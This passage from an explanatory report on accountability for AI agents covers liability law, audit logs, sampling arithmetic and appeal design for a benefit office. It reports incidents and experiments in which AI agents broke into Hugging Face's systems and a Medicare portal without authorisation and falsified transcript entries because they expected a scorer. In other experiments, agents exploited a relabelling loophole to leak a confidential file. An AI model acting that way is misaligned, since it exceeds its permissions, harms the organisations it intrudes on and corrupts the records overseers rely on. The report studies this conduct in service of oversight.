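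Moffatt still had to prove negligence by showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

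The case has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list post, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The chatbot also only gave advice. The duty of care came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, so the ruling does not decide what a public office owes a claimant. It does illustrate that a tribunal may have little patience with an organisation that blames its own software.

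### Statutes on autonomy, products and oversight

California has put a similar principle into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another party was at fault.

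The law therefore removes an excuse without making anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still raise Matthias's argument in court as a claim about foreseeability, but would have to support it with facts about the particular system.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, helps injured people more because they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt them in national law.

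The refused family would probably gain nothing from the directive, even in an EU country. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as a missing benefit payment. The family might have a claim if the episode caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct before harm occurs. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding whether people qualify for public benefits, so the Friday routine would be hard to defend under Article 26.

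These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Neither article gives a family a right to compensation.

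EU law would not bind a benefit office in Britain, though it could bind the vendor if it also sells its software in the EU. The office could still write the substance of Articles 14 and 26 into its contract and staff rules without waiting for legislation.

### Paying without blame

The tribunal in Moffatt's case decided who had to pay without asking which employee had configured the chatbot or whether anyone deserved blame. Liability law can do this because it exists partly to compensate victims, and an organisation can pay for a loss that no individual could have prevented. Conversely, a manager may deserve blame for harm that gives the victim no legal claim.

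Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the hope that new liability rules alone will close the responsibility gap. A payment does not explain the refusal, but it can help someone cover their rent, and the threat of having to pay can improve an organisation's decisions.

Under a negligence rule, the office pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose its agents wrongly refuse 50 families a week, costing each family £400. The office can buy a light check that prevents 30 of these errors or a thorough one that prevents 40. The table shows its weekly costs under strict liability.

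| Choice | Cost of checking | Wrong refusals | Total if every family claims | Total if one family in five claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | £0 | 50 | £20,000 | £4,000 |
| Light check | £4,000 | 20 | £12,000 | £5,600 |
| Thorough check | £12,000 | 10 | £16,000 | £12,800 |

If every family claims, the light check is cheapest for the office. It is also best overall, because the thorough check costs £8,000 more and saves families only another £4,000. A negligence rule could lead the office to choose the same check if a court knew enough to require it. The office would then pay nothing to the remaining 20 families, who would bear £8,000 of losses themselves.

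Strict liability also has the advantage of giving an office a financial reason to ask whether it should use the agent for refusals at all, because the office pays for the errors that remain even after it has met the standard of care. Under a negligence rule, an office that has met that standard has no such reason.

The weakness appears in the last column, where only one family in five claims and the office saves money by not checking. The light check pays for itself only if more than a third of wrongly refused families claim, and people about to lose their homes may lack the time or advice to do so. Automatic compensation whenever the office reverses a refusal would help, but only for errors that somebody discovers. The incentive to check is also weaker in a public office than in a firm, because the money comes out of a public budget and the manager may not notice.

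Strict liability can also make organisations too cautious. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade on a blockchain, predicts that people who bear full liability for an agent will control it tightly and so limit what it can do. Tenants might welcome tighter control over an agent that can refuse them benefits, though the paper counts this as a drawback. They would have more reason to worry if the vendor left the market, or if the office dropped the agents and returned to long delays.

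Liability also has limited influence on the agent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that liability makes organisations more careful about what they deploy and how much authority they grant. A separate safeguard has to stop the agent from taking a shortcut when it acts, such as loosening a tolerance so that a task will finish. In the benefit office, that safeguard is the payment cap, and liability gives the office a reason to build it.

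### Agents as legal persons

A few proposals would make the agent itself liable. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no feelings and cannot go to prison, so an agent's lack of a conscience is not a decisive objection. A victim could sue one defendant, the agent, without tracing a chain of developers, vendors and deployers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes one such scheme, the ETHOS framework, which combines a global register of agents with special legal entities that must carry insurance. *The Agent Economy* discusses agents that deposit their own money as security, with larger deposits for those with poor records. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* outlines a future in which the law treats an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and later as a responsible individual.

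The main danger is that the people who profit from an agent could use its legal personality to avoid liability. Suppose the benefit office registered the assessment agent as a separate legal entity with £10,000. If the agent wrongly refused 40 families and each lost £400, they would be owed £16,000 but could recover only £10,000. The law could prevent this by requiring enough insurance or by making the office pay the rest. But the office can buy insurance without making its software a legal person, and if it has to pay the rest anyway, the families gain little from being able to sue the agent.

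## Keeping records, auditing and investigating

An inquiry into the refusal of the family's claim depends on records kept at the time, regardless of who has to answer or pay for the refusal. A manager can ask a caseworker months later what she remembers, but an agent may retain nothing about a claim after processing it, and by then the vendor may have replaced the version that flagged the claim.

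### What to record

For each step of a claim, the office needs to know which agent acted, which version it was, who authorised it, what information it had, what it did, and who approved the action. The table shows what this record would have looked like for the family's claim.

| Question | Entry in the log | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Fraud-check agent, the vendor's March release | Nobody can tell whether the faulty version is still in use |
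| On whose authority? | The vendor set the risk score; the manager let the payment agent stop payments | The caseworker seems to have acted alone |
| With what information? | One payslip, covering one month | The income figure looks like an average |
| What did it do? | Raised a flag, with a reason | Investigators see only the refusal |
| Who approved? | A caseworker, in a batch of 50, without opening the file | A batch confirmation looks like a review |

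The assessment agent's decisions depend on its model, its instructions, its permissions and the corrections it has learned from, so the office should keep a copy of the whole agent as it was on the day of the decision, rather than only recording the model's name. An investigator could then rerun the claim with twelve months of income and see whether the agent still refuses it. She should do this several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

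The approval entry should also show whether the caseworker confirmed the refusal or did nothing, since the software treats no response as agreement. The log should also include decisions made higher up, such as the manager's choice to allow three hours for reviews.

### Identifiers and append-only logs

An agent identifier is a name or number that belongs to one agent and appears on everything it does. Identifiers are easy to copy, so a system can give each agent a secret key for signing its log entries. A valid signature proves that somebody with the key made the entry, but the key may have been stolen or the agent may not have been working properly. If all four of the office's agents share one login, the log records only that login, and an investigator may never find out which agent used it.

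The office can issue identifiers to its own agents, but organisations have no common system for recognising each other's agents. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. An identifier must also make it possible to trace someone who can answer for the agent's actions. Törnberg proposes keeping records of what each agent did and where its model came from, to help hold the operator accountable.

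An append-only log lets programs add entries but not change or delete old ones. A common way to make tampering detectable is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing one character in an old entry changes its hash and every later one. If an office sends the latest hash to its auditor every evening, the auditor can detect whether the office has rewritten last month's entries. Without that outside copy, an administrator who controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on.

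Such a log proves that an entry existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the entry was true. The mother's wrong income figure would stay in the log. The log also cannot prove that it is complete, because an act that nobody recorded leaves no gap. The payment system, rather than the payment agent, should therefore write the entries about payments, and the office can compare them with its bank statements.

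### The cost to staff privacy

A log that shows a caseworker confirming 50 refusals in four minutes also shows when she took breaks and how her speed compares with her colleagues'. She has good reason to object if the office collects this data to investigate errors and then uses it in her appraisal. But the log can also protect her by showing that the office gave her only three hours for 50 files.

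The office could replace names with codes, let an investigator look up a name only for a particular case, and record each lookup. Routine monitoring could use figures for the whole team. Staff should know these rules beforehand and have a say in them.

Tenants have privacy interests too, since the log could easily fill up with copies of their payslips, and nobody can delete anything from an append-only log. The office can store the payslip separately and put only its hash in the log. It can later delete the payslip without breaking the chain, but after that nobody can fully reconstruct the decision. The office should therefore keep the documents at least until the family can no longer appeal, and preferably longer, because some errors show up only as a pattern across many claims.

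### How many cases an audit needs

With good records, an auditor can also check decisions that nobody complained about. Suppose she chooses *n* claims at random, decides each again from the original documents and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If agents get 1% of claims wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance is even lower if the error rate is higher, so a sample with no errors supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. To support an error rate below *p* at the same confidence level, an error-free sample must contain about 3 ÷ *p* claims.

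| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, all without an error | Time at 20 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 30,000 | 10,000 hours |

The office could check 300 cases. Checking 30,000 would take all twelve caseworkers more than 22 weeks, and the agents would probably have changed before they finished. An office of this size therefore cannot use sampling to show that a disastrous error is as rare as one in 10,000.

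Even if the auditor finds no errors in 300 cases, the error rate could be just under 1%, which would mean almost 40 wrong decisions a week. If she finds one error, the sample shows only that the rate is below about 1.6%, and she would need about 470 cases with no more than one error to show that it is below 1%. If a fifth of claims are refused, 300 random claims include only about 60 refusals. Finding no errors among those would rule out an error rate of 5% for refusals, but not 1%. Since wrong refusals do the most harm, the office should sample 300 refusals separately.

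The calculation is valid only if the auditor chose the cases at random and recognises every error. It does not apply if the vendor chose the cases or if they all come from one quiet week. If the auditor notices only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports a true error rate below 1.25%.

Finally, the agents must behave the same way whether or not somebody audits them. The auditor can largely ensure this by drawing her sample from decisions the agents have already made. Planted test claims are riskier, because an agent might treat an artificial-looking claim differently. The caseworkers would probably also read more carefully during an announced audit. The auditor needs a new sample for each new version of an agent.

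### An audit duty for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

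For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is ignoring the law or is not covered by it.

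The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Complaints are a poor trigger for enforcing this kind of law because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. The duty produced some public audits, but neither inquiry measured whether hiring became fairer.

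Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, a law aimed at large developers of advanced AI models. Nobody can yet judge its effect, which will depend largely on the standard the auditors apply. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones, in *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), that state laws on AI largely call for companies to write their own safety plan and follow it. An auditor who checks a company against its own plan can tell whether the company followed it, but not whether the plan was strict enough.

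### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Unlike an audit, which looks for errors in ordinary work, an investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone having instructed them to, and two investigations followed. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two nonprofit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation. The two documents run to 37 and 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

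OpenAI had several chances to act earlier, but the people who had to decide either did not have some of the necessary information or did not understand it. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to a run of the same evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a more serious alert on 5 July, the company took the affected service offline, made repairs and resumed its security evaluations two days later. One internal team had already seen agents using an unauthorised channel in late May, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July alert.

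Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 19 July, a further alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins after its own inquiry. Its records also contained an outside account that OpenAI had traced to the agents. The companies established the link by comparing their records, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

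The independent investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned remedies were, so OpenAI's own conduct was largely left for OpenAI to examine.

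OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. They admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

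The unusually rich records included more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main channel and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' step-by-step reasoning. At first, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for contact with the channel. To estimate what was missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the channel, though with a sample of 100 that figure could be wrong by several percentage points.

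The transcripts lacked some basic information, including the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The agents had also chosen their own names, and the investigators did not realise until their third visit that one of these names referred to an agent and not to a phase of a project.

A harder problem was whether the transcripts were accurate. Many agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI was not running an automatic scorer on the transcripts, so agents can change their behaviour merely because they expect an audit. This is a serious problem for any error rate estimated from tests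 that agents recognise.

No team could have read all this in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One summary did not make clear that an act was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but doubted that they would have detected it. If the benefit office investigates its assessment agent, it should at least use a different model and have people read a random sample of the originals.

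The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was sensible for security but prevented anyone from testing what the model would have done in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want a full inquiry to cover that question and what in training caused the behaviour, and that METR acknowledges such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

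OpenAI itself chose most of the changes it described in August. Its monitoring now covers the agents' reasoning, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most useful change may be to the rule for doubtful alerts. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued while its significance was unclear. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident.

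Politicians wanted more than the two reports. Members of the House of Representatives had asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI supplied only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones. One member, Greg Casar, objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, as CNA reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public had received a great deal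 of information, which is one of accountability's three phases, but another phase, debate about OpenAI's own decisions, had only begun.

### The Medicare portal

In the other case, the delay was a bigger problem than the records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public statistics from a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Most of the dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

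| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has noted the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The Prime Minister's office has been told | 19 September | 8 |
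| The Prime Minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |
| A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 6 October | 12 |

The hearing took place 109 days after the event, and nobody outside OpenAI received a warning for the first 83 of those days. OpenAI discovered the incident only because it had kept records of old runs and searched them after the Hugging Face intrusion. The company is now spending more than $500,000 a day on such a search, reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. OpenAI was thus the only organisation able to start the process of holding itself to account.

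Kwon gave two reasons for the wait of at least 29 days. OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Its staff also saw the breach as a technical matter and wrote to technical contacts, as he explained in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until a daily check the following afternoon. The government then took another week to inform its leaders, so OpenAI was not responsible for the whole delay.

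The hearing did at least produce an apology and some specific commitments, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The company promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and to review its agents' runs back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said that real-time monitoring had since allowed the company to report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, although this is OpenAI's own account of a single case.

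The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI supports. A legal deadline would stop the company from waiting for more facts before reporting, but it would apply only once somebody had discovered the breach. Even without a law, the benefit office's contract could require the vendor to report any suspected fault within 48 hours to a named manager and a deputy, to preserve the version concerned, and to let the office's own auditor choose which records to examine. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so the office would also need somebody with the time to check them and the authority to suspend the fraud-check agent during the check.

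## Testing, contesting and changing the rules

An investigation may show which rule allowed a bad refusal, but not whether a different rule would have done better. The benefit office should test that before applying a new rule to 4,000 claims a week. To do so, it has to keep the agents, the claims and the goals the same, change only that rule, and compare the results. Testing each agent by itself is not enough, because the same agents can behave well under one set of rules and badly under another.

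### One market under five trading rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) used this method on a small simulated market. Four buyers valued a product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The largest possible total gain per period is (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120, because a fourth trade would lose money.

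Language models played all the buyers and sellers. Their values, costs and basic instructions stayed the same, and only the trading rule changed. Four models each played 10 markets of five periods under each rule, for a total of 1,000 periods.

| Trading rule | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches buyers with sellers | 88.6% |
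| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one at a time and accept an offer, make one or pass | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices and buyers choose | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | Buyers name prices and sellers choose | 66.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% |

The rule also affected who benefited. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers did.

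The models' performance depended on the market rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gain in the call market but 35.2% in the continuous double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the auction (81.4%) than in the call market (63.8%). An office that tests a model under one set of rules therefore can't assume that the result holds under another.

Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs, with short prompts, and does not present the percentages as estimates for real markets. But they are good evidence that rules matter even when nothing else changes.

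### Searching for a harmful rule

Red-teaming means looking for a system's failures by trying to provoke them. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to the rules around agents. In the test game, three agents hold 12 units between them and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short at the end, the game eliminates all of them. The paper compares five rules, which differ in whom the game eliminates after an earlier round fails: nobody, a random agent, an agent chosen by vote, the poorest agent or the richest. Elimination stands for practical consequences such as shutting an agent down or restricting its resources.

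Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets. Changing only the rule altered the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations. If the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer agents could reach it without the poorest. But they can also contribute nothing in the first round and let the game eliminate the poorest.

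In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent lost its place 81% of the time when the rule included a sentence identifying it as the one to be removed. When Chen deleted that sentence but kept the payoffs the same, the figure fell to 22%. In three-round games without the sentence, it rose back to 65%, because the agents saw who lost their place first and worked out the rule. Keeping a rule secret from agents therefore gives only temporary protection.

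Chen concludes that no rule is a safe default. Waiting until the end was the safest rule on average for six of the seven models, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under that rule, compared with 9% when the richest agent was at risk. Chen recommends repeating the test whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes. The figures apply only to a simple game in which agents could not talk to one another.

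### Counting attempts as well as breaches

Two rules can produce the same number of breaches for different reasons. In the main experiment of *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), an agent has a confidential file and can pass it to a specialist in its own organisation or to a better-paid one outside. Passing it outside requires approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content. Each set of rules applied to 384 runs.

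| Rules | Runs with a breach |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Automatic check of the file's current label | 22 |
| Automatic check of the file's origin and approvals | 0 |

With the written rule, the agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. With the check on origin, they attempted forbidden transfers in 51 runs, and the check stopped them every time. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the job legitimately. An office that counted only breaches would miss this difference and might remove a check that was preventing dozens of breaches.

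All 22 breaches under the weaker check came from runs in which the agent could change the file's label by reformatting or relabelling the file. The researcher had built in this loophole, but nobody told the agents to look for it. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, committed 18 of the breaches. Neither of the two best results proves safety, because zero breaches in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%.

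A second experiment set a limit of 30 units on agents' requests for computing power. Some agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 when they could see the limit. The effect was small, at most 16 of 256 requests compared with 2 when the limit was hidden. It disappeared when agents were told to request only what the task needed. The benefit office could check for a similar effect by looking for payments just under its £500 cap.

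### What simulated staff leave out

These experiments are useful for rules that govern agents, but much of what happens in the benefit office depends on caseworkers. Language models can simulate caseworkers too, and the group's average behaviour may look realistic. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people had chosen whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. They tested nine models and focused on the one closest to the human average.

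That model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off, but its agents were too alike. In one network, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. They also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Making a fifth of the agents play at random improved some of the results but did not fix this.

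A simulation of the benefit office could therefore miss the new caseworker who opens every file, or the pressure her colleagues put on her to stop. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) argues that simulating employees can make a pilot less likely to fail but cannot replace it. It also recommends checking whether the simulated employees reproduce the known effects of past policies. Simulated caseworkers who read all 50 files every Friday would be a poor guide to how the office's real caseworkers behave.

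A pilot with real staff can be fairly small. Suppose the office hides 200 invented wrong refusals among a month's real claims, and shows the reason for the flag on half of them. Caseworkers catch 35 of the 100 with a reason and 20 of the 100 without. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.35 × 0.65/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.062,

so the gap of 15 percentage points is about 2.4 standard errors, and chance would rarely produce it. With only 20 invented claims in each group, catches of 7 and 4 would give the same percentages, but the gap would be about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be luck. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger in both cases, because one caseworker's decisions tend to resemble one another.

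### Challenging a decision

Tests will not catch every bad rule, so the people affected need a way to challenge decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Recourse means telling people what they could change to get a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that a person who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct, while a person who contests it thinks it was wrong.

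A letter telling the mother that she would qualify if she earned £200 less a month offers recourse, but it doesn't help her because her normal income is already low enough. To contest the refusal, she needs to know that the office treated one unusually good month as normal.

British law gives people some rights to contest automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has special rules for significant decisions based solely on automated processing, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and make it easier for organisations to use automated decisions, provided they have safeguards. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists four: organisations must tell people that the process is automated, let them put their case, give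 them access to meaningful human intervention, and let them contest the decision.

If a caseworker confirmed the refusal in a batch without opening the file, the office would find it hard to argue that her confirmation meant the decision was not solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local government, says that a review by a person has to be prompt and that a competent reviewer has to really consider the case.

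Housing Benefit also has its own appeal system. At Herefordshire Council, for example, a tenant has one calendar month to ask the council to reconsider a decision. A different officer then reviews it and replies within another month. The tenant can instead go straight to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the council.

A tenant who doesn't understand a housing benefit decision has a month to ask for written reasons. Hackney Council's *Housing benefit disputes and appeals* gives her a further 14 days after receiving them to seek a review or appeal. If the council changes its decision after she appeals but leaves her no better off, *The Housing Benefit and Council Tax Benefit (Decisions and Appeals) Regulations 2001* treat the appeal as one against the new decision, so the council can't end her appeal by making a change that doesn't help her.

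Shelter's *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals* says that people can complain to the ombudsman about delay or poor handling. The ombudsman can recommend a remedy after the council has had a chance to investigate, but none of these routes is fast enough for a family whose rent is due in nine days.

### An appeal route for the benefit office

The office can offer a quicker internal review without taking away the right to go to the tribunal.

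| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter gives the income figure, the months it covers, the reason for any flag, the agents' part in the decision and the ways to challenge it | Sent with the refusal |
| Challenge | The tenant or an adviser phones, writes or visits, and the office continues or restarts any existing payment | One month, longer in exceptional circumstances |
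| Review | An independent reviewer decides the claim again from the original documents | Five working days, or two if the rent is due within a fortnight |
| Answer | The reviewer responds in writing to each point the tenant raised | The day of the new decision |
| Missed deadline | The payment continues and the case goes to the director | Automatic |
| Tribunal | The tenant appeals, with or without an internal review first | The legal time limit, usually one month |

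Assigning a different officer is not enough to make a review independent. If the second caseworker has the same Friday screen, three hours and manager as the first, she will probably make the same mistake. The reviewer should report to the director instead of the team manager, and reach a view before seeing the agent's decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise recommends a structurally separate appeal unit with set timelines and a duty to answer substantial points.

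If the office refuses a fifth of its claims, or 800 a week, and 5% of those tenants ask for a review, there would be 40 reviews a week. At an hour each, they would take slightly more than one full-time caseworker. If 20% asked, the reviews would take 160 hours a week, or more than four full-time caseworkers. A sudden rise in challenges would also be a reason to stop the agents from proposing refusals until somebody finds the cause.

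Paying during the review is the most expensive part of this design. Suppose one extra payment is £150, and the office cannot recover it if the refusal turns out to be right. If the refusal was wrong, the office owed the money anyway, and stopping it costs the family £400 in late fees and other losses. If *p* is the chance that the refusal was wrong, continuing to pay is better overall when 400*p* is greater than 150(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above about 27%. If a family facing eviction would lose £3,000, the threshold falls to about 5%.

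This gives every tenant who loses an existing benefit a reason to ask for a review, even when their case is weak. A five-day limit keeps the cost down, and the office could allow only one paid review per decision.

### How appeals change the rules

A successful appeal helps one family but doesn't change the rule that caused the error. The reviewer should record whether each error came from a slip, a missing rule, a bad rule or a fault in an agent. If three successful appeals in a month have the same cause, the manager should have two weeks to change the rule or explain publicly why not. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed.

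The office also has to look for wrongly refused families who did not appeal. If only one in five appeals, three successful appeals imply about 15 wrong refusals. The office should be able to use the logs to find other claims with a single month's payslip and a flag.

The engineers could also use reversals to retrain the assessment agent. They are better evidence than Friday's confirmations because somebody read the documents. But they come only from tenants who appealed, so the agent might learn to favour people who resemble them, such as those with access to an adviser. The engineers should test any retrained agent on other claims before using it.

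Organisations don't always welcome challenges to their AI systems. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists responses such as denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting ways to complain and making slow or symbolic concessions. In one of its cases, an American state replaced its algorithm in 2019 after a federal court ruled that the state had violated due process.

Publishing information alone does not solve this. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that describes Canada's federal register of AI systems as offering "visibility without contestability". The paper also asks who can actually use each means of holding a system to account. At the benefit office, the family can use the review, the tribunal and the ombudsman, but only the office can enforce the vendor's contract or order an audit. A tenants' group that could demand an audit could raise problems that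 no single appeal reveals.

### Agents that vote on their own laws

Agents can also help write rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tests this in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishing game GovSim in which each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that catches less makes up the shortfall from its savings, and leaves the game for good if they run out.

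After each catch, the agents discuss the situation and may propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and reports its effects. The agents then vote, and a law that wins a majority applies automatically in later rounds. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group.

The experiment compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk. Eight models each played five times under each condition, for 40 runs per condition. A group counted as surviving if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

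| Condition of the lake | Sustainable catch per round (the group needs 35) | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Making laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points under abundance, but the advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity. The evidence for the increase is moderate, with a *p*-value of .035 that rose to .211 after correction for six comparisons. "Survival" does not always mean that the whole group remained, because the measure allows the agents to vote members out.

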